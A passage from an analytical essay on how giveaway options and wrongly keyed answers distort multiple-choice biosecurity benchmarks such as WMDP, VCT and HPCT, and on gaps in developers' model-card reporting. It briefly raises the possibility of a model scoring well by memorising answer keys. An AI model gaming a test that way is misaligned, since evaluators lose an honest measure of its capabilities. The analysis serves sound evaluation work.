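Examiners have a standard way to estimate knowledge from a multiple-choice score. If a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, a four-option score *S* equals 0.25 + 0.75*k*, and therefore

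*k* = (*S* − 0.25) / 0.75.

On the flawed test, this correction turns the 61% score into 47%, although the model knows only 30% of the answers. The formula removes just the marks expected from blind guessing, so it counts marks from shortcuts as knowledge and gives 28% even to a model that knows nothing.

An evaluator who had measured the choices-only baseline *c* and the share of wrong keys could use

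*k* = (*S* − *c*) / (1 − *w* − *c*)

instead. With a baseline of 0.458 and 5% wrong keys, this gives the correct 0.30. But it works only if everything in the baseline comes from shortcuts. On WMDP-Bio, some of it probably comes from knowledge of biology, and subtracting the whole baseline would make a model look more ignorant than it is. The estimate is also less precise. An error of one point in the score becomes an error of 1.3 points in estimated knowledge on a sound test, but 2 points on the flawed one.

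### False alarms and false reassurance

Shortcuts can raise a false alarm about a weak or middling model. Suppose a developer runs a fuller evaluation of any model that scores above 60%. To reach that score, a model would need to know 47% of the answers on a sound test, but only 29% on the flawed test. The developer could therefore spend time and money evaluating a model that it would have cleared using a sound test.

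Wrong keys, by contrast, lower the scores of the most knowledgeable models. If the developer's threshold were 95%, a model that knew 93% of the answers would reach it on a sound test. On the flawed test, only a model that knew every answer would be expected to reach it. A developer could therefore report that a very knowledgeable model had stayed below the threshold.

Ho and Berg, like the WMDP paper, consider a low score more informative than a high one. A low score is more reassuring if the test contains shortcuts, because the model did badly even though it could use them, but less reassuring if many keys are wrong, because correct answers are then marked wrong. Strong models scored below 60% on the MMLU virology questions, many of which had wrong keys.

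Both flaws also narrow the gap between models' scores. A model that knows 95% of the answers beats one that knows 30% by 49 points on the sound test and by 32 on the flawed one. This matters when developers judge a new model against those already available, as Reflection AI does in its report on Beam. In that report, a "Limited" risk rating means the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models.

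On WMDP-Chem, the 408 chemistry questions of the same benchmark, Beam scored 62.4% and GLM-5.3, the best model tested, scored 78.2%. On a sound test, that 16-point gap would mean a 21-point difference in knowledge. If the chemistry questions had the flaws assumed here, it would mean a 32-point difference. Understating the difference does little harm in this case, because Beam is behind, but if a new model were well ahead of the rest, the same flaws would hide part of its lead. The size of the effect in chemistry is not yet known, because O'Brien and colleagues screened only the biology questions.

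### When a comparison with experts is fair

Developers often interpret a score by comparing it with the scores of human experts. The best-known example comes from the VCT, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions readers to consider the benchmark's limits when interpreting this gap.

People also use cues and lose marks to wrong keys, so a flawed test does not automatically favour the model. If people and the model are equally good at using shortcuts, the flaws narrow the gap between their scores without changing who is ahead. For example, an expert who knows 90% of the answers would beat a model that knows 70% by 15 points on the sound test and by 10 on the flawed one.

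Comparing a model's score with experts' scores is unfair when one side is better at using shortcuts. Suppose an expert and a model each know 60% of the answers, and on the remaining questions shortcuts work for the expert half the time and for the model 90% of the time. The expert would score 80% and the model 96%, although they know the same amount. Evaluators could check for this by giving some of the experts the options without the questions, as they do with models.

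Answers are hard to guess in the VCT's multiple-response format, so wrong keys lower the experts' and o3's scores by the same proportion, provided the errors are spread evenly over the items each would otherwise get right. If 15% of the items had a wrong key, the experts' 22.1% and o3's 43.8% would become 26% and 52% with all keys corrected. The model would still score twice as high, but the gap would grow from 22 points to 26.

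Wrong answer keys may not affect all test-takers equally. Experts who share the question writers' misconceptions gain marks on wrongly keyed items, and so does a model that has memorised the keys.

Experts also tend to answer only some of the questions. The announcement of the VCT, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists when each comparison used only questions in that expert's specialty. This is fairer than comparing the model's score on all the questions with an average over many different subsets, because the model and the expert are graded with the same answer keys. Small subsets still give erratic results. In SecureBio's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, the only expert to beat the model on World-Class Biology had answered just two questions, so one wrong reference answer could have lost that person half the marks.

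Experts and models also need to be tested under matching conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes expert baselines for several of these tests. The experts answered in the same multiple-response format as the models, had not seen the questions before, and had 15 to 30 minutes for each one. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Models tested without web search were therefore at a disadvantage, which makes their lead more impressive, though a tired expert with 15 minutes may not show everything they know.

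Zhang and colleagues found that access to language models made novices 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. Such ratios depend heavily on the test format. If access to a model raised the share of answers a novice knew from 10% to 40%, the ratio would be about 4 on a test where guessing earns nothing, 1.7 on a sound four-option test and 1.3 on the flawed one. Six of the eight task sets were agentic, open-ended or multiple-response, so guessing probably did not distort the result much, but the same ratio on an ordinary multiple-choice test would reflect a very different gain in knowledge.

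Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also treats experts answering within their own specialty as a demanding baseline. It says evaluators need to know more than a model's quiz score, and describes trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon with or without the model's help. Trials like these avoid wrong answer keys and giveaway options, but their results depend on the quality of the grading.

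If the test's makers correct a key or drop an item, they have to rescore the experts' answers as well as the models'. Otherwise, a new model's score under the corrected keys would be compared with an old human score that the errors had lowered.

### What developers report

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common public benchmarks were the VCT, parts of WMDP, and parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on everyday biology research. Models already scored close to the maximum on the WMDP and LAB-Bench parts. Ho and Berg considered the VCT the most informative because it tests practical laboratory knowledge, whereas many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz.

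Four of the eight developers had published no biological risk tests that Ho and Berg knew of. One was xAI, whose Grok models now come from SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives scores on all three benchmarks, so the older tests remain in use even though strong models have little room left to improve on them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the VCT among its automated biology tests, alongside longer tasks and exercises with experts. The table compares these documents with two reports on open models.

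| Model and source | Reported scores | Details about the items or scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI | WMDP-Bio 90.0%, WMDP-Chem 85.3%, VCT 67.4%, LAB-Bench 80.7% | Production safeguards switched off |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | VCT 56% | Fixed some tool errors and revised an earlier model's scores |
| Beam, Reflection AI | WMDP-Chem 62.4%, VCT (text only) 52% | Number of questions, 25% chance level for WMDP-Chem, image questions excluded from the VCT |
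| Code World Model, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | WMDP-Bio 78.1%, WMDP-Chem 64.6% | Number of questions, confidence intervals, refusal rates |

None of the four gives a choices-only baseline or lists corrected keys alongside these scores. Reflection AI left out the VCT's image questions because it tested only text, not because it had found them faulty. For WMDP-Chem it used all 408 questions with the benchmark's own keys, so its scores are easy to compare with other people's but include the effect of any errors in the questions or keys.

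Developers correct tests when they notice a problem. Anthropic fixed software errors, and the scores changed only slightly. SpaceXAI changed the grading of MASK, a test of honesty, so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying, and named the new version MASK-Rectified. A biology test with corrected answer keys would also benefit from a new name.

Incentives may partly explain the silence. Ho and Berg point out that developers have reasons to underreport dangerous capabilities or to test for them too little. A developer has a motive to find shortcuts, because they make its model look more dangerous than it is, but gains little by looking for wrong keys, which make a strong model look safer. This is a reason for outsiders to check the keys, whatever the developer's intentions.

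A reader needs to know which version of a test produced a score, and this can be unclear. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 describes a VCT of 322 questions, whereas the July 2026 release that Reflection AI used has 279. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the larger set, or about 167 correct answers. If the new release had only dropped 43 questions that GPT-5.5 always got wrong, its score would have risen to 60% with no change in the model. The makers may have removed questions for other reasons, or replaced some.

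SpaceXAI's card reports a VCT score of 67.4% for Grok but does not state the number of questions or the answer format alongside it. That score is well above Mythos 5's 56% and the roughly 54% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Grok may be better at virology, or the tests may have differed.

A narrow margin of error can make a score look more precise than it is. SecureBio reports a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5's VCT score. A margin that small can only reflect how much the score varied when the model took the same test at least ten times, because the choice of 322 questions alone would add 2 to 3 points of uncertainty. Repeating the test also does not reveal wrong answer keys, since the same keys are wrong every time.

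Excluding refusals can leave even fewer questions to score. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) but beat GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. The test's July 2026 release has 100 questions. If the earlier version was about the same size, Opus 4's adjusted score is based on fewer than ten questions, and one wrong answer key would change it by more than 10 points.

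How much shortcuts and wrong keys matter depends on how the developer uses the score. Anthropic calls a VCT result notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. Wrong keys would probably lower both that average and the model's score, and Mythos 5 is so far above the average that a few faulty items wouldn't change whether its result is notable. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision about risk, and it also relies on experts who probe the model. OpenAI already treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applies extra safeguards (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 is below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, but its card gives no threshold figures alongside the scores, so readers can't tell whether a few wrong keys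 could have affected that conclusion.

### Wrong keys among the last errors

A small share of wrong keys can account for much of what a high-scoring model appears to get wrong. On the flawed test, a model that knows 95% of the answers loses 7.5% of the marks, and two-thirds of that loss comes from wrong keys. For a model that knows 30% of the answers, the loss is 39% of the marks, but only about a tenth of it comes from wrong keys.

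The same effect applies to real scores. If a model never matches a wrong key, wrong keys account for *w* / (1 − *S*) of its apparent errors, where *w* is the share of items with wrong keys and *S* is the reported score. The table uses three assumed values of *w* because no one has published the real rates.

| Share of keys that are wrong | Grok 4.6 on WMDP-Bio (90.0%) | Grok 4.6 on WMDP-Chem (85.3%) | Beam on WMDP-Chem (62.4%) |
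|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% of errors | 7% of errors | 3% of errors |
| 3% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 50% | 34% | 13% |

Grok 4.6 missed about 127 of the 1,273 biology questions. If 5% of the questions had wrong answer keys, about half of those misses would be correct answers marked wrong, and the model's accuracy on the other questions would be nearly 95%.

Grok 4.5 matched the answer key on 90.9% of WMDP-Bio questions. Unless it had memorised the keys, the same reasoning as for Llama 4 Maverick lowers the upper limit on the share of wrong keys from 14–18% to 9–12%.

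Small score differences mean little at this level. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, scores fell by 0.9 points on WMDP-Bio (about 11 questions) and 2 points on WMDP-Chem (about 8 questions), but rose by 1.9 points on VCT and 9.6 points on LAB-Bench. Grok 4.6 may have lost a little of the knowledge that WMDP tests, but random variation could also explain the drops.

Top scores on the newer tests are lower, but strict scoring gives key errors more chances to affect them. Beam scored 61% on the HPCT, another multiple-response test. If 15% of the questions had at least one wrongly keyed statement, those questions would account for more than a third of Beam's misses. The top five models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 60% and 61%, so correcting a single key could change which model ranks first.
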